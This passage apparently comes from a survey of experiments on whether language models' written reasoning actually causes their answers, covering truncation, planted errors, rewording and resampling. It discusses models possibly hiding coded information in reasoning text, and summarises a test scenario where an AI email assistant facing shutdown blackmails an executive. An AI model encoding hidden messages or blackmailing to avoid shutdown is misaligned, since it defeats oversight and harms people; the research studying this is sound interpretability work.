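Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Gemma usually reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, depending on the question set. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full reasoning. The models began sentences with "wait" or "but" about as often after the boundary as before it.

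These positions come from a selected group of questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case where the model answered correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. Because they measured confidence from the answer's first token, they also dropped cases where a different answer began with the same token, as 49 and 420 can. That removed 57% of Gemma's reasoning on the AIME.

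The selection excludes cases in which all of the reasoning was unnecessary. For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer never changed on 59% of Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, and Scalena and colleagues would have excluded all of those that the model got right. If all questions were included, answers would therefore settle earlier on average than these figures suggest. Because the selection removed many of the easy questions, it may also help explain why model type mattered more than difficulty here, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a large difference between easy and hard questions.

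### Is the rest epiphenomenal?

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, a philosophical term for something that has causes but no effects of its own. To test this, they shifted randomly chosen numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| | Later part intact | Later part altered | Later part removed |
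|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier part intact | 100% | 95% with a fifth of its numbers altered, 72% with half | 100% |
| Earlier part altered | not tested | not tested | 61% with a fifth of its numbers altered, 27% with half |

Altering the earlier part did much more damage. But altering half the numbers in the later part changed 28% of the answers, so text after the boundary can influence the answer. In some of these cases the model may have copied an altered restatement of its answer, but that would still be an effect of the later text.

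The comparison is also uneven. When the researchers altered the later part, the model could still read the correct working before it. But they removed the later part before altering the earlier part, which left the model no second statement of the results to use. Some of the gap between 72% and 27% could come from this difference rather than from the boundary. A fairer test would alter the earlier part and leave the later part in place. If the model then kept its answer by following the later text, that would be strong evidence that the later text affects the answer.

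Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, use a more balanced design. They alter the numbers in one step at a time, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered as well. For each step they calculate

N = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

S = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

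score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

where "answer" means the one the model gives after its complete reasoning. N measures whether the model needs the step when the rest of the working is sound. S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the rest is not.

Suppose a model derives a result and then checks it. It gives its original answer 95% of the time if at least one of the two passages is intact, but only 15% of the time if both are altered. For the check, S is 0.80 but N is 0, so a test that altered only the check would find no effect. Zhao and colleagues found that N and S can differ considerably for the same step. In one of their examples, a correct check led the model to the right answer after they had altered the earlier steps, but in another the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

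Many steps still had almost no effect either way. On competition maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 30% of those written by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, though we would expect them to have more if better models depended less on their text. This comparison is rough, because a model that repeats itself more will have more low-scoring steps even if it relies on its reasoning just as much.

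### Unneeded and idle

Let e be the earlier part of some reasoning, t the rest of it, and A(e, t) the answer the model gives after both. The two claims are then:

- t is unneeded if A(e, nothing) = A(e, t).
- t is idle if A(e, t′) = A(e, t) for every relevant text t′ that could take its place.

Cutting the reasoning short tests only the first claim, because the only alternative to t that it tries is leaving t out. A proofreader who finds no mistakes on a page leaves it unchanged, but would have changed it if there had been a mistake. Similarly, a model may recheck its working and confirm its answer. The check is unneeded in that case, even if a different result would have changed the answer.

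An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the reasoning before the cut was idle, because the model could still read that part when it answered. Even when an experimenter removes all the reasoning and the answer stays the same, this shows only that the model didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer, and it may still have used the reasoning when it was available.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the clearest evidence that a model can answer correctly without its answer depending on its written reasoning. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of two-option question. For each model and kind of question, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed.

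The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On one task, deciding whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, this changed more than half of every model's answers. Reasoning added little to accuracy on this task overall. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 87.4% without it and 87.8% with it. The models therefore often followed incorrect reasoning on a task they could usually answer correctly without any.

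Removing a single step is an even weaker test than removing everything after it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or changing one step rarely matters, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the other steps. If two lines both state that x = 7, a model may be able to answer with either one removed, but not with both removed.

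### When the answer does change

A changed answer is stronger evidence of an effect, but cutting the reasoning changes several things at once. The model loses both the content of the missing text and its token positions, which can help some models even when they contain only filler. The experimenter also prompts the model to answer immediately.

Lorup's results give a rough idea of how much forcing an answer matters. He compared Qwen3.5-9B's answers when it ended its reasoning by itself with its answers at a set length in another attempt, forcing an answer if that attempt was unfinished. In three sets of attempts at 1,276 hard problems, the natural endings gave 9, 17 and 32 more correct answers. The effect is small, but it means that forced answers can make later text look slightly more necessary than it was.

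Forced answering can also make the wrong sentence seem decisive. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that a late calculation may follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan. Suppose a model decides in sentence 5 to convert a number to decimal and completes the conversion in sentence 40. Forced answers will probably be wrong until sentence 40, so the answer will appear to depend entirely on that sentence and not on sentence 5.

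They therefore compared forced answering with resampling on 20 pieces of reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten difficult maths problems. For each sentence, they had the model write 100 continuations from just after it and 100 from just before it, then compared the final answers. Of the continuations from before the sentence, they used only those that began with a sentence of different meaning. Calculations had the largest effect under forced answering, but plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, mattered more under resampling.

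The methods disagree because only resampling captures the effect a sentence has through later ones. The jump in confidence that Scalena and colleagues measured may likewise come at the sentence where a result first becomes available rather than the one that made it likely, so earlier sentences that leave confidence flat are not necessarily idle.

### Detecting an answer in the activations

Forcing an answer after every sentence is slow, so researchers often train probes to detect from the model's activations whether its answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues trained theirs on MATH-500 and used it to stop gpt-oss-20b early. One setting saved 26% of the reasoning tokens and kept 98% of the original accuracy on that set. On the logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

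But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A model reading about Napoleon and a telephone may represent both the date and the invention before it has concluded whether there is an anachronism. A probe could combine the two and predict the conclusion, even if the model combines them only later, while writing its reasoning. Stopping early with a probe leaves this question open because the experimenter, not the model, acts on the probe's output.

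Testing whether a model uses information in its activations requires changing them. Cox and colleagues first averaged the activations just before the reasoning, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". They then scored new questions along the direction given by the difference between the two averages. In pairs with one question of each kind, the "yes" question scored higher more than 90% of the time on three of the four tasks, except for one model on one of those tasks. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most, the figure was 69–88%.

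They then added multiples of this direction to the activations while the model wrote. This changed more answers than adding an equally large random direction at right angles to it, so the direction could affect the answer. But they added it at every token, including those of the final answer, so some of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards saying yes or no. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model normally carries an early answer through to the end.

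Even when the model uses an early answer, that answer may affect the final one through the text. In some of the altered runs, the model wrote a false premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and gave the answer that followed from it. In others, the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them, which suggests that the early answer affected the final one without going through the text. Cox and colleagues also tried the method on one model trained specifically to reason. They could partly predict its answers before it began to write, but adding the direction rarely changed them.

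## What inserting errors shows

Cutting the reasoning short shows whether a model needed the rest of the text. Experimenters insert a mistake into the reasoning to find out whether different text would have changed the answer. They do this in three ways, which differ in what happens to the text after the mistake.

Suppose a model writes that four boxes of 12 pens hold 48 pens, that 43 remain after someone takes 5, and that the answer is 43. An experimenter changes 48 to 47.

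| Procedure | Text after the mistake | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model continue | The model writes it again | The question and the text before the mistake |
| Keep the later text | Unchanged | Everything except the altered step |
| Force an answer | The experimenter removes it | The question and the text before the mistake |

If the model continues from the inserted error that 4 × 12 is 47, it may write that 42 pens remain, or it may correct the error. Letting it continue measures the step's total effect. Keeping the later text, including the line that gives 43 as the answer, tests only for a direct effect. Forced answering removes the later correct lines and gives the model no chance to correct the error in writing.

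### Mistakes by task

Lanham and colleagues used a separate model to insert a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, then had the 175-billion-parameter assistant write the rest and answer. They did this for all eight question sets and again summarised the results as an area over the curve, which is larger when the answer changes more often. The area was 0.52 on algebra (AQuA), 0.31 on logic (LogiQA) and only 0.07 on the easier school science questions (ARC Easy). The other five sets fell between 0.11 and 0.23.

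On every set, the area was larger for mistakes than for truncation, by 0.05 to 0.11. On ARC Easy it was 0.07 for mistakes and 0.02 for truncation, which suggests that some reasoning the assistant did not need could still have changed its answer. Chance may explain part of the difference. The assistant chose its words partly at random, so some answers would have changed even if it had rewritten the text without a mistake. Flawed edits probably had the opposite effect and made the difference smaller. The rewriting model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, but some of its other edits may have given the assistant no reason to change its answer.

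A changed answer can also be ambiguous. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The mistake affected the answer but didn't determine that choice, since the correct option was slightly closer to 6%. A strange sentence might also disrupt a model regardless of what the sentence means. Experimenters can exclude most such cases by counting only the specific wrong answer that the mistake implies.

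### Ignoring, repairing and copying

An unchanged answer has at least three explanations. The model may have ignored the altered step, noticed the mistake and corrected it, or copied the answer from a later line that was still correct. Only the first is evidence that the step was idle. To correct the mistake, the model has to process it, and copying a later line still uses the reasoning.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered a number in correct solutions to school maths problems and had GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 70B continue the solutions. They checked by hand that carrying the wrong number through would give a wrong answer. Sometimes a model pointed out the mistake before correcting it. At other times it reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, which Yee and colleagues call an unfaithful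 recovery.

All three models recovered more often when the inserted number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high, and for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 the increase was mainly in silent recoveries. If the models had ignored the number, as silent recovery seems to suggest, its size would have made no difference. GPT-4 also recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the experimenters had inserted the wrong number twice.

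*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for cases in which models silently repaired their own mistakes. The search found none, except on questions that had probably been in the training data. Models may therefore make silent repairs mostly when someone else has planted the mistake.

Recent reasoning models often express doubt as they recover from inserted errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems that all nine could solve. They stopped the reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and inserted material such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued the reasoning eight times. In most conditions, the models reached the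 right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. Larger models were generally more robust.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait", were central to these recoveries. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could also more than triple the length of the reasoning. The inserted text therefore strongly affected what the models wrote, even when the answer stayed the same.

Better models also seem to be better at finding mistakes. On a test of locating the first mistake in arithmetic reasoning, von Recum and colleagues list GPT-4 at 44% and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, at 91%. A capable model that resists a planted mistake may therefore be processing its reasoning well rather than ignoring it. By contrast, the largest chat model in Xin's study nearly always carried a planted arrangement through to its answer. In that task the models wrote one arrangement after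 another, whereas the reasoning models often stopped to check. How often a model follows a mistake depends on how often it checks for mistakes as well as on how much it uses its written reasoning.

### Copying the stated answer

Keeping the text that follows an inserted error prevents the model from correcting the error in writing, but it can leave a correct answer for the model to copy. Garcia (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, worked solutions to school maths problems, each ending with a line that stated the answer. The calculations and numbers were altered in the first, middle or last third of a solution.

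With an intact solution, the model was right 97% of the time. Altering the first or middle third had almost no effect, but altering the last third cut accuracy to 21%. Most of that fall came from changing the stated answer. When Garcia replaced the explicit answer line with one that gave no answer, altering the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

The other steps were not idle, however. The model got only 6% of the problems right when it saw no solution, so when there was no answer line, it must have relied on the steps for most of its answers. It could apparently make up for one altered third by using the other two.

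Garcia also combined correct and altered steps with correct and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B gave the right answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Altered steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered much more than the steps. But when the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model was not simply copying the last line.

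In a larger experiment, ten models received correct steps followed by a wrong stated answer. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the stated answer 63% of the time, and three models with 7 billion parameters did so 98% to 100% of the time. The rate was 47% for Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion) and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. These figures exaggerate the effect of size, because some of the smaller models received a more forceful wrong ending. With the standard ending, Qwen 2.5 models gave the stated answer 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion.

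The 32-billion-parameter model got 94% of these problems right, compared with 30% when it saw no solution, so it must have taken most of its right answers from the steps above the wrong line. Without this comparison, its resistance to the error could look like evidence that its reasoning was idle. The smaller models were easier to mislead because they gave too much weight to one line, not because they used more of the reasoning.

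The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. The source of the solution mattered less. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong ending 69% of the time when it had written the preceding steps itself and 63% of the time when Garcia supplied them, which was not a significant difference.

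A model that copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning may still need the earlier steps to produce that line. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions and made it answer at successive points. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the complete solution. If an experimenter alters an early step but keeps the final line, the test does not measure whatever that step contributed to the line. Fu and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-R1 had the same limitation.

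Garcia proposes three controls for experiments of this kind:

1. Ask the questions without any reasoning, and check that accuracy is significantly higher with it.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer.
3. Alter the beginning, middle and end separately.

Garcia also recommends repeating the test without the answer line. The first control is needed to interpret an unchanged answer, because a model that can solve the problem alone may not need the text. It matters less when the answer changes, as it often did when Cox and colleagues tested models on questions the models could usually answer alone.

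Garcia suggests that the answer line may also have distorted earlier findings, including those of Lanham and colleagues. But in their experiments the assistant rewrote everything after the mistake, including any line that stated the answer, so the criticism applies mainly to cases where the mistake fell in the last sentence. It applies much more strongly to experiments that keep the text after the mistake.

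### Early and late steps

To score a step's effect on the answer, Zhao and colleagues altered the step and made the model answer immediately, because a model that continues reasoning may correct the mistake. On AIME problems, the steps of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 0.03 on average, out of a possible 1. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Even among steps in which the model appeared to check its work, about 12% scored below 0.005.

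Zhao and colleagues also calculated the average difference between activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then took problems from the AMC, another American maths competition, on which the model had kept its right answer despite an altered step. Adding this difference to the activations at that step, in the most effective layer, made 55% of the answers wrong. Adding a random vector of the same size made only 4% wrong. The scores therefore seem to reflect a real difference in how the model processes steps, and changing the activations may make a step affect the answer when it previously did not.

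Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how a step's influence varies with its position. They altered one step, removed everything after it and calculated

influence = 100 × (m_intact − m_altered) / |m_intact|

where m is the margin by which the model's raw score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for any other answer. If a mistake halves the margin, the influence is 50. If it increases the margin by half, the influence is −50.

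They tested three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on school maths, matching brackets and logic puzzles. They conclude that influence typically peaks 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and that the text after the peak contributes little. Their reported peaks vary more widely, from step 5 of 8 on school maths to the last of 16 steps on the logic puzzles.

All three models got at least 99% of the logic puzzles right, but the average influence of an altered step was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama 3.1 and −52 for Gemma 2. The negative figure means that altering a step made Gemma more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that its reasoning merely rationalised an answer it already had. But if the text had no effect, the figure would be close to zero, so the text did influence Gemma, though perhaps not enough to change its answers.

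Both studies generally found that later steps influenced the answer more, partly because forced answering misses the effects an early step has through later ones. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a step near the end may score low because the earlier steps are already enough for the answer.

When von Recum and colleagues let models continue, early interventions did more damage than late ones. An early mistake can spread through more of the later text, and the model has less correct working to fall back on. The two patterns are compatible, because a model forced to answer immediately writes no later text for the mistake to spread through.

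### Text the model would not have written

Planted mistakes are usually off-policy text, and whether this is a problem for an intervention depends on the cause under study. If the cause is the exact text, its strangeness is part of that cause. But if the cause is what a sentence claims, the strangeness of the text may affect the answer by another route, for example by making the model start checking, which would violate M2.

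Yee and colleagues found evidence of such a route when they replaced ten characters in the text before a mistake. The typos did not affect the logic, but they made all three models more likely to recover from the mistake. An experimenter who inserts a clumsy mistake may therefore underestimate how much a natural one would affect the answer.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes resampling as a remedy. At a chosen point, the model writes many candidates for the next sentence, and the experimenters keep those with the meaning they want. They tried this on a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it faces shutdown and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In some runs, models threaten to expose him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or similar hesitation, and measured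 whether the models still blackmailed him.

When the inserted sentence came from resampling, the reasoning continued as if the sentence were not there in 11.4% of cases. The figure was between 24.5% and 27.6% for sentences that the experimenters wrote by hand, took from another model, or took from the same model in a different context. Resampled sentences also changed the final behaviour much more, sometimes eliminating blackmail, while most of the other insertions had almost no effect.

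The pattern was different on maths problems, where models carried on regardless after 9.2% of handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that this is because corrections in maths depend less on context. This result shows that off-policy text does not always make reasoning look less influential than it is. Most planted-error experiments use maths, so the blackmail result is weak grounds for dismissing them.

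Resampling does not strictly satisfy M1, because the model still writes the replacement sentence. But the question and the preceding text are the same for every sample, so chance determines which sentence comes next. This satisfies M3, because nothing else that affects the answer can influence the choice.

The method can also measure the effect of a mistake the model makes on its own. Bogdan and colleagues describe a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first allowed four binary digits for each of the five 6s, giving 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The share of continuations that ended in the right answer fell over sentences 6 to 12, as the model pursued the wrong idea. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal instead. Forced answering did not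 reveal the importance of this sentence. Bogdan and colleagues call such pivotal sentences thought anchors.

Replacing a sentence once may not be enough, because the same idea may reappear later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With only two possible outcomes, a fall in blackmail from 60% to 57% would give a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

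Resampling can test the effect of a mistake only if the model sometimes makes that mistake. A capable model may make too few suitable mistakes to collect on questions it almost always gets right, which are also the questions where its reasoning is most likely to be causally idle. Experimenters then have to insert mistakes themselves, and more capable models are likely to correct more of them.

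## What rewording shows

Inserting a mistake changes the wording of the reasoning as well as its content, so if the answer changes, either could be the cause. In a rewording test, experimenters try to change only the wording, for example by replacing "four boxes of 12 pens hold 48 pens" with "there are 48 pens, because each of the four boxes contains 12". If the model is just as accurate afterwards, it did not need the original wording.

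The test is mainly meant to detect codes. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, gives the example of a model that chooses between a bulleted and a numbered list to record one bit of information, which it uses later. A reader would see only a formatting choice. The model's answer would depend on its written reasoning, but not on what the reasoning means in English.

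### Rewording the opening sentences

Lanham and colleagues tried this with their 175-billion-parameter assistant. A language model reworded the first sentence of each piece of reasoning, then the first two, and so on. The rewording model was not shown the question, so it had no reason to steer the text towards the right answer. The assistant then continued from the reworded opening and answered. On almost all of the eight question sets, the assistant was about as accurate as with the original wording, however many sentences had been reworded.

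They did not reword complete pieces of reasoning because the final sentences almost always state the answer, so a good rewording would state it too and the assistant could copy it. This was a sensible precaution, since Garcia later found that some models mostly give whatever answer the last line states.

The test could detect a code much more easily on algebra, where reasoning had added 15 points to the assistant's accuracy, than on the other sets. On the easier school science questions, a code responsible for the entire gain would have added less than a point. The assistant also wrote the rest of the reasoning in its own words, so a code could have reappeared there, much as the models that Macar and colleagues studied often returned to ideas the researchers had removed. Rewording could also have corrected some answers and spoiled others without changing overall accuracy.

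### Training on reworded reasoning

Another approach is to train a model on reasoning that has been reworded to remove any hidden code. Roger had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword 10,000 pieces of correct maths reasoning from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model (the version before its training as an assistant) on the reworded reasoning and another on the originals. The two copies were almost equally accurate on competition maths problems.

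In the discussion below the post, Roger estimated how much a code could have contributed. His figures imply a gap in accuracy of about 1.4 points between the two models. If rewording destroyed only a fifth of the information in the wording, destroying all of it might lower accuracy by 5 × 1.4 = 7 points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50. The estimate assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the information lost. That may be wrong because, as Roger notes, a small amount of reasoning might provide most of the benefit.

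One commenter objected that rewording could translate a code instead of removing it. If the rewording model always turned numbered lists into bulleted ones, the trained model could learn the code in its new form. Roger had tried to prevent this by standardising the format and having the rewording model choose its words partly at random. He also tried rewording the text in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent. Accuracy was then slightly lower, but unlike in the main experiment, he had not removed rewordings that were much longer or shorter than the original.

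The rewording also changed some of the content. In one example, the original reasoning correctly gave csc 330° as −2, followed by a pause to double-check. In the reworded version, the same value was followed by a statement that it was wrong. Accuracy held up despite such errors. The experiment shows that a model can reach this accuracy without the original wording, but it doesn't rule out that the original model used that wording.

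### What an unchanged answer shows

If a model's answers stay accurate after its reasoning is reworded, this is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. It doesn't show that the content of the reasoning controls the answer, because rewording would also leave accuracy unchanged if the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

In the single-step tests of *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, rewording a step mattered as rarely as deleting it. Steps that strongly disturbed the model's later activations when deleted also tended to do so when reworded, so the activations did not clearly distinguish the two changes either.

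Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, built models whose reasoning should respond to rewording in known ways. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of puzzle. One version learned to write ordinary reasoning, another to write reasoning in a fixed code that replaced numbers and key terms, and another to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before answering. They measured the effect of rewording as

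score = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

where p is the probability of the model's original answer after its own reasoning, and p′ is the probability of the same answer after the reworded version. The score is zero if rewording has no effect and approaches −1 as p′ approaches zero.

Rewording lowered the score of the model that used a code, so the test can detect a code. On one kind of puzzle, however, the signal weakened later in training. Liu and colleagues also expected a score near zero both for ordinary reasoning and for reasoning about the wrong puzzle, so they had to replace the text with irrelevant reasoning to distinguish the two.

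The score can also make a small effect look large. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.50 scores −0.74, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 scores −0.67, though in the second case the model would still nearly always give the same answer. Experimenters should therefore count changed answers as well.

### Combining changes of wording and content

To show that meaning matters, experimenters also have to change the content. This always changes some words too, so the rewording test serves as the control. The table gives the most natural reading of each combination of results.

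| | Changing the content changes the answer | Changing the content does not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording does not change the answer | The meaning of the text controls the answer | The text may be idle, or the model may have corrected the change or used other steps |
| Rewording changes the answer | The model may need the exact text, or the rewording may have lost a detail or disrupted the model | The answer depends on the surface of the text, as it would with a code unrelated to the apparent meaning |

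The evidence that a model's answer depends on the meaning of its reasoning is strongest when changing the content produces the answer that the new content implies. Such changes affect the answer much more often on some tasks than on others. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that altering a step led a 9-billion-parameter model to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 40.9% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. Since altering a step rarely made the model's school maths answers wrong, finding that they also stayed the same after rewording would be little evidence that meaning controlled them.

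The table applies proportionality, as in the example of the pigeon that pecks at anything red. If every way of writing that the boxes hold 48 pens leads to one answer, and every way of writing that they hold 47 leads to another, the cause is the stated quantity, and the exact sentence is too specific a description of it. If only the original sentence leads to the original answer, the description of the cause should include the exact wording. On a multiple-choice question, the right description may be broader than a single quantity, because a model might choose the same option whether its working gives 7.1% or 7.2%.

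In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) changed both wording and content in one experiment on school maths. They had a model write correct solutions at several lengths, from about 19 words to about 285, with the same calculations each time. They then removed the final step and had other models supply the answer. Replacing a correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by about 5 to 7 points for the Qwen models and by up to about 20 points for some other models.

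Going from the shortest version to the longest raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 2 points, from 97%. For that model, content mattered more than wording. But the same change raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a weaker model, by 33 points. Mistral-7B started at 48%, so it had more room to improve, and it may have needed help to follow the shortest version.

In another test, Wang and Reid cut models' own reasoning from about 300 words to about 27, keeping the same calculations, and found no detectable loss of accuracy on 300 questions. Most of the original words were therefore unnecessary for reaching the answer once the calculations were written down, though they may have helped the model find those calculations.

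### When accuracy falls

Accuracy may fall after rewording because the original wording contained a code, because the new version lost a detail, or because its style disrupted the model. The example that Lanham and colleagues print loses a detail. The original states that being waves is the only similarity between light and sound, but the new version leaves out that it is the only one. That omission could matter on a question about what the two have in common.

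Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording did reduce accuracy in experiments on nine reasoning models. They had another model reword all the reasoning up to a certain point, then let the original model continue. On maths problems, accuracy remained high but fell more consistently than after any of their other six edits. The comparison is uneven, though, because each of the other edits affected only one step.

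Von Recum and colleagues attribute the fall to fewer expressions of doubt. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, compared with about 7% in the reworded text and 8% in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter reasoning after the rewording. The models seem to have adopted the more confident style and checked their work less.

To test whether prompting the models to doubt their reasoning would help, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit on a set of logic problems. This raised the share of problems that the models usually got right by 3 percentage points when the researchers had reworded the first 10% of the reasoning, but made almost no difference when they had reworded the first 90%. "Wait" also helped after other edits, by as much as 20 percentage points when the inserted text was the start of reasoning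 about an unrelated topic. These results make lost doubt a plausible cause of part of the fall, but they don't rule out other causes.

Removing doubt may also change more than the style. "Let me check that" gives a reader information about the writer's confidence and what comes next. In one example from the study, the original reasoning included a question about whether there was a simpler way to represent a two-digit number, and the reworded version replaced it with a decision to use a single letter. This changed the content, even though every quantity stayed the same. Von Recum and colleagues checked 100 rewordings by hand and concluded that they preserved the meaning, but a check focused on the mathematics could easily miss such differences.

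### Telling the explanations apart

Experimenters can check whether a rewording has lost a detail by comparing the quantities, operations and dependencies in the two versions. For arithmetic, Wang and Reid used a program to compare the calculations and their dependencies. They also had a language model judge whether the versions were equivalent. The program tended to reject longer rewordings, while the language model tended to accept them. For the Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, longer wording raised accuracy on school maths by 2.1 points when the program chose the rewordings and lowered it by 1.9 points when the language model did. The result of a rewording test can therefore depend on how equivalence is judged.

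When a model rewords its own reasoning, another writer's style or help is less likely to affect the answer. Long versions of the reasoning raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on school maths by 0.6 points when it wrote both the short and long versions itself, and by 4.1 points when the stronger Qwen3-32B wrote them. Qwen3-32B's long versions were generally longer, which may explain part of the difference. A strong writer could also add enough help to hide a drop in accuracy caused by losing a code in the original wording.

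But a model's own rewording can still be off-policy text. In a pilot study, Wang and Reid checked whether models were likely to begin their normal reasoning with the first token of a longer rewording. All 335 rewordings failed this check, including those the same model had written in response to a different prompt.

To avoid rewriting, Wang and Reid also compared long and short pieces of reasoning that a model had produced for the same question using the same plan. Among 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer versions were 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500. This suggests that length matters little once the plan is fixed. But the comparison selects existing texts instead of intervening on length, and two texts with the same plan can differ in content. In some models the longer versions were more accurate, and in those models the extra text more often contained checks.

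Any effect of unfamiliar style seems unlikely to come from models noticing tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four large reasoning models that someone might have altered their reasoning. When the researchers reworded the first half, the models mostly detected the change at or slightly above chance, and sometimes below it. When told that one step had changed, the models found a reworded step in only a few per cent of cases, but an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5%. The loss of doubt suggests that a model could still respond to a style it cannot identify as foreign.

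The format of a test can also affect its results. In an exploratory experiment, Roger found that asking a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, so that each could be reworded, lowered accuracy by 7% before any rewording. A fair comparison would use the same blocks with the original text.

Models can also be sensitive to phrasing in general. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording questions, lists 12 cases in which rewording a question made a model's answer wrong, though another model had judged the two versions equivalent. The tool can change vocabulary, grammar or the order of information separately. Making these changes one at a time in a model's written reasoning would help identify which surface features affect its answer.

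Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentences in a model's reasoning and kept only the alternatives with a different meaning. Their method could also provide rewordings in the model's own style if an experimenter kept the alternatives with the same meaning as well. The experimenter could then compare the answers that follow each group, and the model would have written both groups in the normal course of reasoning. The experimenter would still have to check the numbers in the sentences, because an automatic similarity measure might treat "the boxes hold 48 pens" and "the boxes hold 47 pens" as equivalent.

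## Whether reasoning that can be bypassed is idle

When a model gives the same answer after an experimenter removes or alters its reasoning, the reasoning may have been idle, or the model may have originally relied on it and switched to another method only because of the intervention.

Geneticists face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gene complex, G₁, that produces some trait, and another, G₂, that is inactive while G₁ works but takes over if G₁ fails. Switching off G₁ leaves the trait unchanged, even though G₁ had been producing it. To discover this, a geneticist can switch G₁ on and off while keeping G₂ inactive. If the trait comes and goes with G₁, G₁ is a cause of it. The geneticist can also switch off G₁ and vary G₂ to test whether G₂ can produce the trait alone.

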